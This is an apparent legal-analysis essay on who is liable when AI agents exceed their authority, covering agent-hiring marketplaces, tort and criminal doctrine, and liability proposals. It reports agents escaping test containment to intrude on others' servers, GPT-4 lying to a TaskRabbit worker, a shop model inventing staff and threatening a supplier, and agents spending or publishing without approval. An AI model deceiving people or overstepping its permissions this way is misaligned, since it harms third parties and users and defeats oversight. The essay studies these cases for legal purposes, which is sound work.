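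Neither Romano nor Independent Tribune names a host, vendor or testing firm that anyone has sued over these incidents. If someone did sue, the defendants could bring claims against each other, much as a shop that sells a faulty appliance can seek compensation from the manufacturer. Those claims would depend heavily on the contracts between them. Romano advises companies to settle in writing whether an agent may access outside systems and who pays if it exceeds its limits. The victim hasn't signed these contracts, so they can't limit what it recovers. A human worker who receives an agent's order is in a different position, because the worker can at least read the order and refuse it.

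### Why intent is hard to find

*When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* (Stan, 2026) observes that the law would be clear if a person had broken out of a test and into another company's computers. The law is harder to apply to an AI agent because of the word "intentionally" in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

Suppose an engineer starts a security test in the evening and goes home. Overnight, the model leaves the test environment and copies passwords from a stranger's server. The engineer intended to run a test. Her employer can intend things only through its people, and they all intended the same. We would call the copying deliberate if a person had done it, but under the appeals court's reading of "whoever", a program cannot be a defendant. Apparently, then, no possible defendant intended the intrusion.

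Shumaker, another law firm, sees the same problem in any statute that depends on what a person knows, intends or causes, because a court has to decide whose state of mind goes with the agent's acts. No court has yet decided this for an agent that entered a system on its own. Perplexity could easily answer that any intent to enter the private parts of Amazon's site belonged to the customer who had sent the agent there, but OpenAI could not, because no customer had sent its agent.

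Perplexity knew exactly where its agent was going and had received a written demand to keep it out, so intent would have been fairly easy to prove. Amazon's claim failed at the earlier step of proving access, because the judges thought that someone else had entered the system. In the Hugging Face incident, no customer's browser stood between OpenAI and Hugging Face. On the appeals court's reasoning, it should therefore be easier to show that OpenAI accessed the system, but much harder to show that it meant to.

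A prosecutor could still prove intent in some versions of the engineer's story. If she had checked the test from home at four, seen where the model was and let it carry on, the rest of the intrusion would look intentional. South Korea's Supreme Court drew a similar line between what the prime minister did before he knew of the plan for martial law and what he did afterwards. If her manager had chosen the stranger's server as a target, the intrusion would be ordinary hacking, with the model as an unusually capable tool.

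The case against a developer is harder to make if it knew only that its model might enter a system without permission. That looks like recklessness or carelessness, and the part of the Act that Amazon relied on requires intent. After several public incidents, a developer can hardly claim to be surprised that models sometimes escape containment, but knowing this is not the same as intending it. A court would also have to resolve any doubts in the developer's favour, as the appeals court did for Perplexity.

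That caution makes sense when somebody might go to prison. The engineer probably shouldn't be imprisoned, and the popular Roman rule, under which a soldier's knowledge made no difference, shows how harsh the alternative would be. The caution makes much less sense when the stranger only wants the cost of repairing his server. Because the same words govern prosecutions and private claims, the victim of an unintended intrusion may get nothing under the Act, however careless the developer was.

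His better claim is for negligence, which does not require intent, and each new incident makes the next one easier to foresee. In TechRadar's article, an adviser at the security-training company KnowBe4 argues that "misconfiguration" sounds like bad luck but may turn out to be an admission. Investigators will want to know why the agent had access it didn't need and whether anyone was watching. KnowBe4 has a commercial interest in companies worrying about this, but the argument is sound. If Irregular did leave a model connected to the internet during a hacking test, a court could find that careless without any theory of machine intent.

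The developer would probably reply that it took the usual precautions and could not have foreseen this particular route. In California, a new law, Assembly Bill 316, prevents it from avoiding liability by blaming the technology itself. It could still argue that others, including the victim, shared the responsibility. That argument would be weak if the developer had known about the intrusion and kept quiet, since a victim can't change passwords or warn customers if it doesn't know about the intrusion.

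## People hired or instructed by AI agents

OpenAI's models needed no human help to enter Hugging Face, because a program ran their commands. For physical work, such as carrying a parcel upstairs, an AI agent still has to find a person, who is the closest modern counterpart to Caesar's legionary.

### How RentAHuman works

RentAHuman is an online marketplace, launched in February 2026, where AI agents can hire people. Its founder, Alexander Liteplo, built it over a weekend, according to Gadget Review's *Rent-a-Human*. From the descriptions on the RentAHuman site and in heise online's *Rent a human*, a job goes roughly like this:

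1. The requester, who may be a person or an AI agent, posts a task with a location, a price and the proof that the worker must send back. An agent can do this through a software connection without opening the website.
2. People apply. An agent can also search the profiles by skill or location and message someone directly.
3. The requester chooses a worker.
4. The worker does the job and sends the proof, such as a photo.
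5. The requester approves it, and the platform releases the money, which it has been holding in escrow.

The worker learns very little about who is behind the task. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected the 303 listings that were public on 20 February. Ninety-nine came through the platform's software connections, although a person may have supervised some of them. Of the 303 requesters, 300 were labelled as human in the platform's data, including those behind all 99 of these listings.

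The labels had improved a little by the end of May, when *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) audited 981 listings, all but one from RentAHuman. Of the 779 that advertised a real task, 72 carried a label linking the requester to an agent or bot. But users or the platform supply the labels, which don't show who controls a task. HRD's *AI’s latest side hustle* points out that the client may be an anonymous developer's agent, running in another country and paying in cryptocurrency.

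Requesters learn much more about the workers. About 31% of the tasks in YeckehZaare's audit asked for proof of identity, 37% asked for a photo, and 24% required the worker to use or verify an online account.

It is also unclear whom the worker has a contract with. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), by an Iranian lawyer who signed up to see the site as a worker does, lists the agent's developer, the company that owns the account and the platform as candidates. The terms of KlawWorker, a similar site, describe it as an intermediary that is not a party to the work agreements and not responsible for the "quality, legality, or outcome of jobs". A worker who accepts such terms and then gets into trouble has to find the deployer, but third parties, such as a homeowner whose door the worker has broken, never agreed to those terms.

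### Registered profiles and finished jobs

In December 2026 the RentAHuman front page advertised more than 787,000 profiles but gave no figure for completed jobs. Independent evidence suggests there were far fewer completed jobs than profiles, at least in the first months.

The harshest report came from the German newspaper Die Zeit. Artificial Studio summarises it in *The AI story that was too good to be true* (2026), a post that also advertises the company's own AI tools. The researcher Christopher Helm had found the platform's data unprotected and downloaded it in February. More than 400,000 of the 500,000 profiles were duplicates, and every profile showed zero bookings.

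Mehta and Deshkumar found a little more activity that month. Their 303 listings offered places for 12,049 workers, mainly because some were for hundreds of people to follow a social media account. Their figures for how many places had been filled conflict. One implies 295 places, or about 2.4%, and another is 0.8%. Requesters had marked 37 listings as completed, but 35 of those showed no worker hired. One of the researchers followed an Instagram page for one listing and sent a screenshot, but the requester never accepted the application or paid.

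According to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*, an agent called Adi offered WIRED reporter Reece Rogers $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material to Anthropic. When Rogers hesitated, the agent sent him ten messages in 24 hours and then an email.

Some jobs seem to have been finished. Futurism's *Liberation Day* mentions a man in Tokyo who held a sign at the Shibuya crossing saying that an AI had hired him, and describes holding signs in public as the site's usual job. According to the company's own account, Y Combinator's *RentAHuman*, customers have used the site to collect in-store photos, find people for a video shoot and record household chores for training robots. By the end of May, requesters had cancelled 531 of the 981 listings in YeckehZaare's audit, though a cancelled listing may only mean that the requester changed plans. The number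 of people who have worked for an AI agent through the site is unknown, and the number of profiles is a very poor guide to it.

### AI agents as managers

An AI agent that manages a business instructs the same people repeatedly, so it has more chances to exceed its authority than an unknown client who hires a marketplace worker for one job. The company behind RentAHuman mentions an AI-managed laundromat among its experiments. It says it learns from these experiments how agents recover from operational failures, but it doesn't describe the failures.

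In 2025, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs set up a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. A Claude model chose the stock and prices, and could hire Andon Labs staff by the hour to restock the shelves. According to Anthropic's published account, the model described a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs. When a real employee replied that no such person existed, the model threatened to find another restocking service. It later told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie, and Anthropic staff pointed out that it couldn't.

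Nobody was harmed, because the staff knew the program was experimental and could safely contradict it. They also worked for the two companies running the experiment, so they could ask a colleague what the model was allowed to do. A stranger hired through a marketplace can't do that. Mehta and Deshkumar found that an account named Cursor Agent, after a programming tool, had posted seven software and design jobs. They think a coding assistant may have been hiring people without the programmer's knowledge. If so, anyone who took one of those jobs might have billed a programmer who didn't know about the work.

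### What the worker is liable for

In civil law, following instructions is usually no defence for someone who harms an outsider. Under the American Law Institute's Restatement of Agency, an agent or employee remains liable for his own wrongs even when he acts within his authority. English law takes much the same approach, which is why the cotton brokers were held liable.

It therefore often makes no difference to the victim whether an AI agent exceeded its authority. Suppose an agent tells a worker to take away a neighbour's generator. The worker would be liable even if the company's chief executive had given the order, because the chief executive has no right to the generator either. The agent's authority matters much more if the generator belongs to the company that deployed the agent. The company might complain that it never agreed to the removal, and the worker could reply that he reasonably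 relied on the company having put the agent in charge of the site.

An employer is vicariously liable for an employee who follows an AI agent's instructions in the course of work, even if nobody can be vicariously liable for the agent itself, so the victim can sue the employer as well as the employee. Some employees can also recover their own losses. California's Labor Code requires an employer to repay what an employee loses by obeying the employer's directions, even unlawful ones, unless the employee believed at the time that they were unlawful.

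These rules generally don't help independent contractors, and it is uncertain whether a RentAHuman worker is one. The UK Supreme Court decided in 2021 that Uber drivers were "workers" with a right to the minimum wage, largely because Uber tightly controlled their work. JURIST reports that an Amsterdam appeals court reached the opposite conclusion about similar drivers in January 2026. The lawyer argues that the more exactly software specifies a task, the stronger the case for employment. That may be right for someone who works at the laundromat every day, but it is harder to accept for someone who photographs one shop sign for $10.

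Criminal law gives more protection to workers who don't know they are taking part in a crime. Under the doctrine of innocent agency, someone who uses an innocent person to commit a crime is as guilty as if he had committed it himself, and the innocent person is not guilty. In *R v Michael*, an English case of 1840, a mother gave her baby's nurse a bottle of laudanum and called it medicine. The nurse saw no need for it and left it on the mantelpiece, where a small child found it and gave the baby a fatal dose. The mother was guilty of murder, although neither the nurse nor the child had known what was in the bottle.

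People tricked into committing a crime may still struggle to prove their innocence. In February 2017 two women smeared a nerve agent on the face of Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, at Kuala Lumpur airport. Both said men had hired them to play pranks for a video show. Four North Korean suspects flew out of the country on the day of the attack. Malaysia charged the women with murder, which carried the death penalty. Prosecutors dropped the murder charge against one after two years. The other pleaded guilty to a lesser offence and went home a few weeks later.

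An AI agent could divide up a crime in much the same way. In JURIST's example, someone tells an agent to find out everything about a person's daily routine. The agent pays one worker to note when somebody leaves a building each morning, another to photograph a house in the afternoon, and a third to record which car is parked outside at night. The lawyer asks whom a prosecutor could point to. In principle, it is the stalker who typed the instruction, although finding him may be hard. But if a deployer gives the agent a lawful goal, such as checking a debtor's address, and the agent devises the stalking by itself, there may be no guilty person behind the innocent ones, as innocent agency requires.

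A worker can't protect himself by deliberately avoiding the truth. The US Supreme Court set out the usual test for wilful blindness in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011). The defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact is true, and must take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. This is narrower than the manifest-illegality test for soldiers, because a worker who never suspected anything isn't wilfully blind, however obvious the problem would have been to someone else.

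### A parcel, a generator and a photograph

Suppose a company allows its AI agent to send samples only to existing customers, but the agent hires a courier to take a sealed box containing a prototype to a rival firm. The courier has only carried goods for someone he honestly thought was entitled to send them, which Mr Justice Blackburn wanted to excuse in the cotton case. He has committed no crime, and he could hardly have discovered the mistake, since couriers aren't supposed to open boxes. In a real listing from Mehta and Deshkumar's collection, an agent called Clawdia asked for someone to deliver an item to a particular person in Barcelona at an exact time, and nothing in the listing gave whoever took the job reason to worry.

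The courier's position would be different if the agent offered $500 for a ten-minute trip and told the courier to keep the box away from the police. In *United States v. Jewell* (1976), a man had agreed to drive a stranger's car from Mexico to Los Angeles for $100. He noticed a hidden compartment in the boot but didn't look inside. The compartment held 110 pounds of marijuana, and an appeals court upheld his conviction.

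**Removing equipment.** An agent that manages a building site tells a worker to collect a generator and deliver it to a buyer. The generator, worth $6,000, belongs to another contractor. The worker probably owes that contractor $6,000 for conversion, the wrong that the cotton brokers committed, because he took the contractor's property and delivered it to someone else. He is not a thief, because he honestly believes that the seller owns the generator. If he is an employee, the contractor can also sue his employer. This mistake is easier to catch than the courier's, because the generator may have the contractor's name on it and the worker can often ask someone on the site.

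A worker whom an AI agent hires to photograph a home can usually do so lawfully from the street. If the agent tells him to go inside, he needs the permission of whoever lives there. *AI is hiring* (Mixon, 2026) asks who authorised the entry when an AI agent sends a stranger into an occupied apartment. A landlord's agent may have no right to let him in without notice, just as Perplexity's customers could not give it rights over Amazon's systems that they didn't have. Deliberately entering someone's home is trespass even if the person entering mistakenly believes he has permission, so a worker who goes in without asking the tenant could be liable even if the agent sent him a door code.

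Taking the photograph from the street gives the worker the least reason to hesitate, but it may do far more damage if the client is a stalker. The platform can notice the danger more easily because it can see that three listings concern the same person, though simple screening would not be enough. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven rules to detect signs such as shared passwords, requests to open accounts, and contact outside the platform. The rules flagged 52 of the 303 listings, with one false alarm, but a plain request to photograph a house would have passed all seven.

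### The nearest human

These rules describe what a court should decide, while *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, is about whom people actually blame. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human often absorbs the blame in the same way, even with little control over what happened, and that this protects the system. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. Much of the blame fell on the pilots, who suddenly had to take over from automation that normally did most of the flying.

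Case studies can show that this happens, but not how often. Experiments give the idea partial support. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues asked people about crashes in which a human and a car's software shared control. People mostly blamed whichever one had made a mistake if only one had, but when both had, they blamed the software less than the human.

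A 2025 experiment, *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, is closer to ordinary work. Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues asked mock jurors about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer on a scan. When an AI system had spotted the brain bleed and the radiologist had overruled it, nearly three-quarters sided with the patient, compared with a little over half when no AI was involved. When the AI had missed it too, the radiologist fared about the same as one working alone. So the AI hurt the radiologist's case only when the radiologist had disagreed with it. A worker who follows an AI agent's instructions is more like the radiologist who agreed, which is mildly reassuring, though a scan that both the AI and the radiologist misread is quite different from a worker entering a stranger's home.

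Elish's worry seems most justified on a marketplace, because the police and the victim's lawyer will probably find the worker before the client. The worker may have sent the platform proof of identity and a photo that places him at the scene, while the client may be known only by an account name and a cryptocurrency wallet. In YeckehZaare's audit, 75% of the tasks labelled as coming from an agent or bot involved physical action, against 45% of those labelled human. Those listings came from only 20 account names, so the difference may not last, but it makes sense that AI agents would hire people for physical work.

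The opposing argument is that the nearest human may be the only one who can still prevent the harm. In March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Federal investigators found that the car's software had detected her more than five seconds before the crash but had not recognised her as a pedestrian, that Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while the software was driving, and that the safety driver had been looking at a phone. Prosecutors charged the driver but not Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation. This looks like a crumple zone, and letting Uber off entirely is hard to defend. But the driver's job was to watch the road, and someone who had been doing so could probably have braked.

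People are also more likely than software to refuse. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan, Rilla and colleagues gave human volunteers and AI models instructions to cheat on someone else's behalf. The humans refused openly dishonest instructions much more often than the models did. If the law exempted workers from all liability for doing what an AI agent asked, they would have less reason to refuse.

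That is a good argument for expecting the worker to knock on the apartment door or read the label on the generator, but not for blaming him for what he couldn't see. Asking the AI agent may not help him find out. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 describes a test in which the model had to get a worker on the errand site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. The worker asked, half joking, whether the client was a robot. The model answered that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

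## Statutes and proposals on who answers for an AI agent's unauthorised act

Lawmakers have paid little attention to people in the position of the TaskRabbit worker who asked whether the client was a robot and got a false answer. The new laws deal with companies that make or use AI, and most scholars proposing rules for AI agents have concentrated on them too. The main exception is the computer scientist Mark Burgess, who argued in August 2026 that responsibility should fall on whoever accepts an instruction.

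### California bars one excuse

California's Assembly Bill 316 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. The law, now *Civil Code section 1714.46*, applies when someone sues a person or firm that "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm. Defendants may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but they may still argue that they did not cause it, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was at fault.

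Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's reasons for writing the bill include cases where AI had coaxed children into self-harm, according to her office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025). She had a different problem in mind from agents that overstep their permissions.

AB 316 removes a defence but creates no new liability, so the victim still needs grounds for a claim. Those grounds will usually be an old rule, set out in the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, that people are responsible for injuries they cause through lack of ordinary care.

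Suppose a company's AI agent told a contractor to empty the wrong storage unit, and he threw away a stranger's furniture worth $8,000. If the stranger sues in California, the company can't defend itself by saying that the agent acted on its own. It is less clear whether the company can argue that the agent exceeded its authority. If the company only means that the software is to blame, this could be the same forbidden defence. But the company might also use the agent's limits to show that it was careful, for example by proving that it had restricted the agent to one unit and tested the restriction. A court should probably consider the second argument and disregard the first. The limits would then help the company only if it had reason to think they would work, so an untested setting wouldn't count.

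It is doubtful whether the contractor "used" AI, since the company used it to instruct him. This may not matter much, because his natural defence is that he reasonably trusted the instruction, which AB 316 doesn't affect. The company's right to blame other people is a greater risk to him. Because it can no longer blame the software, it has more reason to blame him for not checking the number on the door.

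In a newer case, California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over several alleged cyberattacks, including the Hugging Face incident. According to Blycha and colleagues, the state accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing very capable models without adequate safeguards, and of misleading the public about safety. The court has not yet ruled. Even if California wins, the judgment may not address the legal consequences of an agent exceeding its permissions, because a developer can be careless whether or not anyone limited what its agent was allowed to do.

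### The European directives

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software, including AI, as a product. If a defect in a product injures someone, damages private property or destroys private data, the manufacturer must pay without proof of fault. Importers can also be liable, as can distributors and online platforms in some circumstances. A firm that merely uses an AI agent is not liable under the directive unless it has substantially modified the product.

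The agent's authority matters only indirectly. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Blycha and colleagues point out that a court must consider reasonably foreseeable uses and the product's ability to keep learning after its sale. An agent that ignores its user's limits may well fail this test, but so may one that respects every limit and still hurts somebody.

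Many unauthorised acts fall outside the directive because it does not cover purely financial loss or damage to property used only for business. For example, a company whose agent spends $40,000 against a $10,000 limit gets no compensation under it.

The directive is more favourable to the contractor than California's law. Suppose the furniture came from the stranger's home, and a court finds that a defect in the agent caused its loss. Under Article 13, the contractor's contributing mistake doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the stranger. The manufacturer can only try to recover a share from the contractor afterwards, if national law allows that. But if the stranger sues the contractor first and the contractor pays the $8,000, he can't claim it from the manufacturer under the directive, because his own loss is purely financial. He would have to rely on national rules about sharing a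 loss, or on his contract.

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 for claims that depend on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. In some circumstances, courts would have presumed that a defendant's fault had caused what the AI did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

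This directive would have put no new duty on people who receive an AI agent's orders, but its withdrawal may still affect them. The stranger can easily prove that the contractor removed the furniture, but it is much harder to prove that a careless decision at the company led the agent to choose the wrong unit. The directive's presumption would have made the company easier to sue, giving the stranger less reason to sue the contractor.

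### Keeping an agent within its authority

Several scholars would rather prevent agents from overstepping. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, gives the example of a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The instruction leaves open which platform to use, what to sell, and how to find customers. A human agent in doubt would sometimes have to ask, and Kolt suggests training AI agents to be uncertain about their principals' goals so that they ask more often.

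Kolt also thinks that AI agents should owe their users something like the loyalty that human agents owe. The companies that build them have their own interests, and an agent might use a customer's confidential information to train a new model. Loyalty would protect the user, but not necessarily anyone else. A perfectly loyal agent might send the contractor into the stranger's unit if that would benefit its user.

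In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues worry about "AI henchmen", agents that are loyal to their principals and willing to break the law for them. They argue that the law could give AI agents duties without giving them rights, and they want developers to design agents that refuse illegal orders. Such agents would help the contractor if the user wanted the stranger's furniture stolen. They would help a supplier much less, because ordering $40,000 of laptops is legal, and this order is wrong only because the company had allowed $10,000.

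Desai and Riedl rely on the computer systems an agent has to deal with. An AI agent acts through application programming interfaces (APIs), which accept requests from other programs in a fixed format and can reject them. In one of their examples, a historian called Marla asks an agent to acquire books on an obscure theory and forgets to set a maximum price. Competition between two sellers' pricing programs has pushed the cheapest copy of one book to $24 million. The agent tries to buy it, but Marla's card company declines the payment because it exceeds her credit limit, without having to work out what she really wanted.

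A credit limit would block the purchase of a $24 million book, but it reflects what the card company will lend, not what Marla has allowed. If her limit were $5,000 and the book cost $2,000, the purchase would go through. Desai and Riedl note that a cautious customer can ask for an alert about any payment over $250 and can dispute a charge afterwards, but both safeguards require action from Marla, whom they describe as absent-minded.

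They also argue that a seller can check an online buyer's identity and ability to pay better than it can check a human agent's story, and that firms can refuse requests from agents that keep making mistakes. This is true, but a buyer's ability to pay doesn't prove the agent's authority. Blycha and colleagues point out that current technical protocols can show that an agent exists and has technical permission to act, but not under what legal authority it acted or whether anyone validly granted that authority. The contractor has even less to go on if his only instruction is a text message with a unit number.

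### Finding the step that left the task

If prevention fails, a court has to reconstruct what happened. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, proposes using the interaction log, a timestamped record of the user's instructions and approvals and of everything the agent did. The court would pick out the harmful step and ask four questions about it:

1. Had a person set an overall goal?
2. Does a chain of smaller goals and actions in the log connect that goal to the harmful step?
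3. Was the step within the agent's stated abilities and permissions?
4. Did it cross a high-risk boundary without confirmation, for example by affecting a third party or doing something irreversible?

If the agent pursued the user's goal in an unauthorised way, Yao compares it to an independent contractor. The user is generally not liable for methods he neither controlled nor approved, and liability tends to fall on the developer or deployer that let the agent use them. If the agent replaced the goal with another, Yao compares it to an employee who has abandoned his work to do something of his own, which lawyers call a frolic. The user is then not liable, and the developer is strictly liable for a defective design.

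Yao tries this out on four cases, one of them a scenario based on lawsuits:

- **The Davos sponsorship.** Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum. While he slept, it agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He couldn't pay, and eventually spent nearly 4,000 euros to attend. The log would probably show an unauthorised method of reaching a goal that he had set, so the developer or deployer may be liable if it set no spending cap and required no confirmation.
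- **The invented cases.** In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers filed a brief citing court opinions that ChatGPT had made up. The lawyers bear most of the blame if the software warned them to check its citations. If it presented the inventions as genuine sources, its developer may share the blame.
- **The companion chatbot.** Over many conversations, a chatbot drifts into encouraging a vulnerable user to harm himself. Nothing he asked for leads there, so the developer is strictly liable.
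- **The hit piece.** A software maintainer rejected an agent's code, and the agent published a personal attack on him. The person running the agent had let it write a blog and didn't read the post first. That person's liability depends on how much freedom he knowingly gave it, and the developer or deployer may be liable for letting it publish without review.

The log is a good way to divide a loss between a user and the firms behind the software, but other people are sometimes involved. In the Davos case, the organisers were dealing with an AI agent that had committed Heyneman, a stranger to them, to paying $31,000. They could not hold him to the deal unless the agent had apparent authority, and a short email to him before they treated it as settled would have avoided the dispute.

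Yao's treatment of the invented cases comes closest to a rule for people who carry out an AI's instructions. A professional who relies on a consultant must question the advice, and is partly at fault for following a clearly unreasonable recommendation. If the consultant hides how uncertain the advice is, the consultant bears more of the blame. Yao would apply the same rule to AI, with the developer in the consultant's place.

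That seems right for the lawyers, who chose to use ChatGPT and could have looked the cases up. The contractor didn't choose the agent and can't see its log while standing outside the storage unit. The log might clear him a year later, if it still exists. Yao warns that the firms most likely to be sued also keep the records, and wants courts to count missing or selective logs against them.

Yao's rule about frolics also does not fit easily with AB 316, because a user in California can't simply plead that the agent acted on its own. He would have to show that he was not at fault, for instance because he had no reason to expect what the agent did.

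### Developers, deployers and a Roman purse

In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) asks which rule would give everyone the right incentives. He would generally make developers strictly liable, to encourage them to improve their systems and warn people about remaining faults. He makes an exception for harm that results from a deployer's free and informed choice. If an AI system greatly benefits people other than its users, as self-driving cars might, he would spread the cost of accidents more widely, perhaps through compulsory insurance.

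Deployers would be liable for carelessness, and the law would expect more care from those who knew more about a system's risks. Herbosch argues that a doctor who uses a simple tool to classify scans, after a thorough warning about its weaknesses, should be liable for a bad result almost regardless of fault. The driver of a self-driving car should face a milder standard, because the car could go wrong in more ways than anyone could explain to him. This test doesn't depend on whether the agent had authority, but a deployer who has learned that its agent sometimes ignores spending limits would have to watch it more closely.

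Deployers can also be at fault before anything goes wrong. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, apply two rules that American courts use for human staff, which make a principal liable for choosing an agent without reasonable care or for failing to supervise it. They also set out the economic argument for making AI providers pay, which is that users often can't spot defects or repair the ones they find.

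Roman law offers a precedent for limiting what the deployer owes. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, recall that a Roman slave could do business with a *peculium*, a fund his master let him manage. If the master had ordered a deal, the other party could sue him for the full amount. Otherwise, the master was liable only up to the fund's value.

Applied to software, this rule would work quite well for purchases. Suppose a company gives its purchasing agent a wallet holding $10,000, and the agent orders laptops for $40,000. The supplier could claim the full $40,000 if the company had ordered the purchase, but otherwise only $10,000, so it would want to check the wallet's balance before shipping. The rule doesn't help the owner of the furniture, who never did business with the agent. Mukherjee and Chang don't propose to revive it. They want courts to examine an AI system's goals,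 predictions and safety features for evidence of fault by the people who developed, adapted, deployed or used it.

All these proposals aim mainly at the companies and people behind the AI, but their reasoning would treat the storage contractor differently.

| Proposal | Who mainly answers | Does the agent's lack of authority matter? | What it implies for the contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolt | Whoever could best prevent the harm or pay for it | Partly, since careless supervision is enough without it | Little liability, because he can't alter the agent and probably has little money |
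| Desai and Riedl | They offer technical limits instead of a new liability rule | Yes, because the systems around the agent should block the act | He should verify the order or refuse it, though he has no API to help him |
| Yao | Usually the developer or deployer | Yes, it is central | He shares the fault if the order was clearly unreasonable |
| Herbosch | The developer, and a careless deployer | Only as evidence of how much care someone should have taken | A light duty, because he neither chose the AI nor knew its faults |

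### The Downstream Principle

Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, starts from the person or program that receives a request. The argument comes from Promise Theory, which researchers first used to describe a program called CFEngine that had to manage many different computers. An "agent" in this theory is anything that acts independently, including a person. The argument goes roughly like this:

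1. An agent controls only its own behaviour, so "No agent may promise anything on behalf of any agent other than itself."
2. An order is therefore only an attempt to get another agent to cooperate. Burgess calls it an imposition.
3. The recipient can accept all of it, accept part of it or refuse. When someone throws a ball, the catcher decides whether to catch it.
4. The final choice therefore lies with whoever is furthest downstream, and that agent is responsible for what it accepts.
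5. Authority doesn't change this, because it is only a convention that people follow voluntarily.

Burgess then follows an instruction through a typical AI system. The language model is responsible for responding to a prompt. The program around it, which Burgess calls the AI agent, is responsible for acting on the model's reply, however inappropriate. Outside tools, such as a database, are responsible for controlling who can access them.

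This principle makes a good deal of sense because an order takes effect only if someone carries it out. In Seoul, the special forces' helicopters waited because a colonel would not clear them. Engineers also have good reason to build a database that checks each request instead of trusting whoever sends it. The principle also explains why pointing to the person who gave an order is not enough to settle the recipient's responsibility.

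The contractor's freedom to say no doesn't settle who should pay for the furniture. He is responsible for accepting the agent's instruction, but the company is also responsible for accepting the agent's services. Burgess gives the AI agent "ultimate responsibility" for cleaning up any mess involving third parties, the agent's owner ultimate responsibility for the agent, and the end user final responsibility for using the whole system. Since software has no money, the owner would presumably pay. That is a sensible result, but it follows from the owner's position, not from the contractor's freedom to refuse.

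The argument leaves out a reason why causing something makes a person liable for it. The contractor chose to empty the unit, but he did not choose to act without authority, because he thought he had it. Making him owe $8,000 requires a reason beyond his choice, such as that he should have known better.

### When the recipient cannot check or cannot refuse

Suppose the company owns the unit's contents and cancels the agent's permission at noon. The agent sends the order at 12:05, and the contractor checks the agent's digital credential, which still appears valid. Burgess's remedy for an unreliable source is to use several, so the contractor also phones the company's office. The person who answers hasn't heard about the cancellation and tells him to go ahead, so both of his sources are wrong.

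The contractor's only sure protection is to refuse every order from an AI agent, including valid ones. The company could have prevented the mistake much more easily by making sure the cancellation had reached him before relying on it. Burgess also suggests that recipients record how often each sender keeps its promises and watch unreliable ones more closely. A courier who gets daily orders from the same agent could do this, but someone hired for one job has no record to consult.

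The principle is harder to apply to recipients who can't safely refuse. Burgess argues that people submit to authority only by mutual consent, "even under threat of force". At Brundisium, Antony had centurions killed because he doubted their loyalty. The soldiers who obeyed him afterwards had consented only in the sense that they could physically have walked away, and such weak consent is a poor reason to punish anyone. Even the strict English judges who tried MacGrowther in 1746 accepted that a present fear of death could excuse a man.

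A bank is in less danger but has a similar difficulty, since it can lose in court for refusing a valid payment, as one in New Zealand did. Telling a bank that it may refuse a payment doesn't help if it is still liable for refusing.

Burgess concedes that users of tools and services often have only a limited ability to refuse, and he treats agents that make no decisions of their own as fully determined by their users. We could extend this treatment to people with no real choice and pass their responsibility back to whoever gave the order, but we would need to know how much choice makes a person responsible. Burgess gives no test for cases such as an employee at an AI-managed laundromat who can refuse an order but may lose her job for it.

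He also accepts that negligence in making or accepting an offer could shift the balance of blame. This concession improves the principle but makes it much less distinctive. A recipient would be responsible for accepting an order he could reasonably have checked and refused, which is close to the duty banks already have when a payment looks suspicious.

None of these laws or proposals would impose strict liability on someone merely for carrying out an AI agent's instruction. The EU directive imposes it on manufacturers and some other suppliers, and Herbosch and Yao would impose it on developers. Blycha and colleagues call strict liability for deployers an open legal question, and warn that it could discourage the use of AI agents unless firms have a practical way to manage and insure the risk. Burgess comes closest to applying it to recipients, but he never uses the term and leaves ultimate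 responsibility with the agent's owner. The contractor could still be liable for conversion, because AB 316 does not change the old rule.

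## Should the downstream operator be liable? The arguments and a worked example

The old rule on conversion can make a contractor pay for a stranger's goods even if he had good reason to trust the order. Whether that rule suits AI agents' orders depends a good deal on how hard it would have been for him to discover that the order was bad. He might have needed only to check a date, or he might have spent a weekend making phone calls that nobody answered.

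### An agent needs hands

An AI agent can't cut up a machine itself, so the owner loses nothing until a contractor carries out its order. The contractor can prevent the harm by refusing, and at a weekend he may be the only person who still can. The threat of liability may also make him careful, but it has no effect on software.

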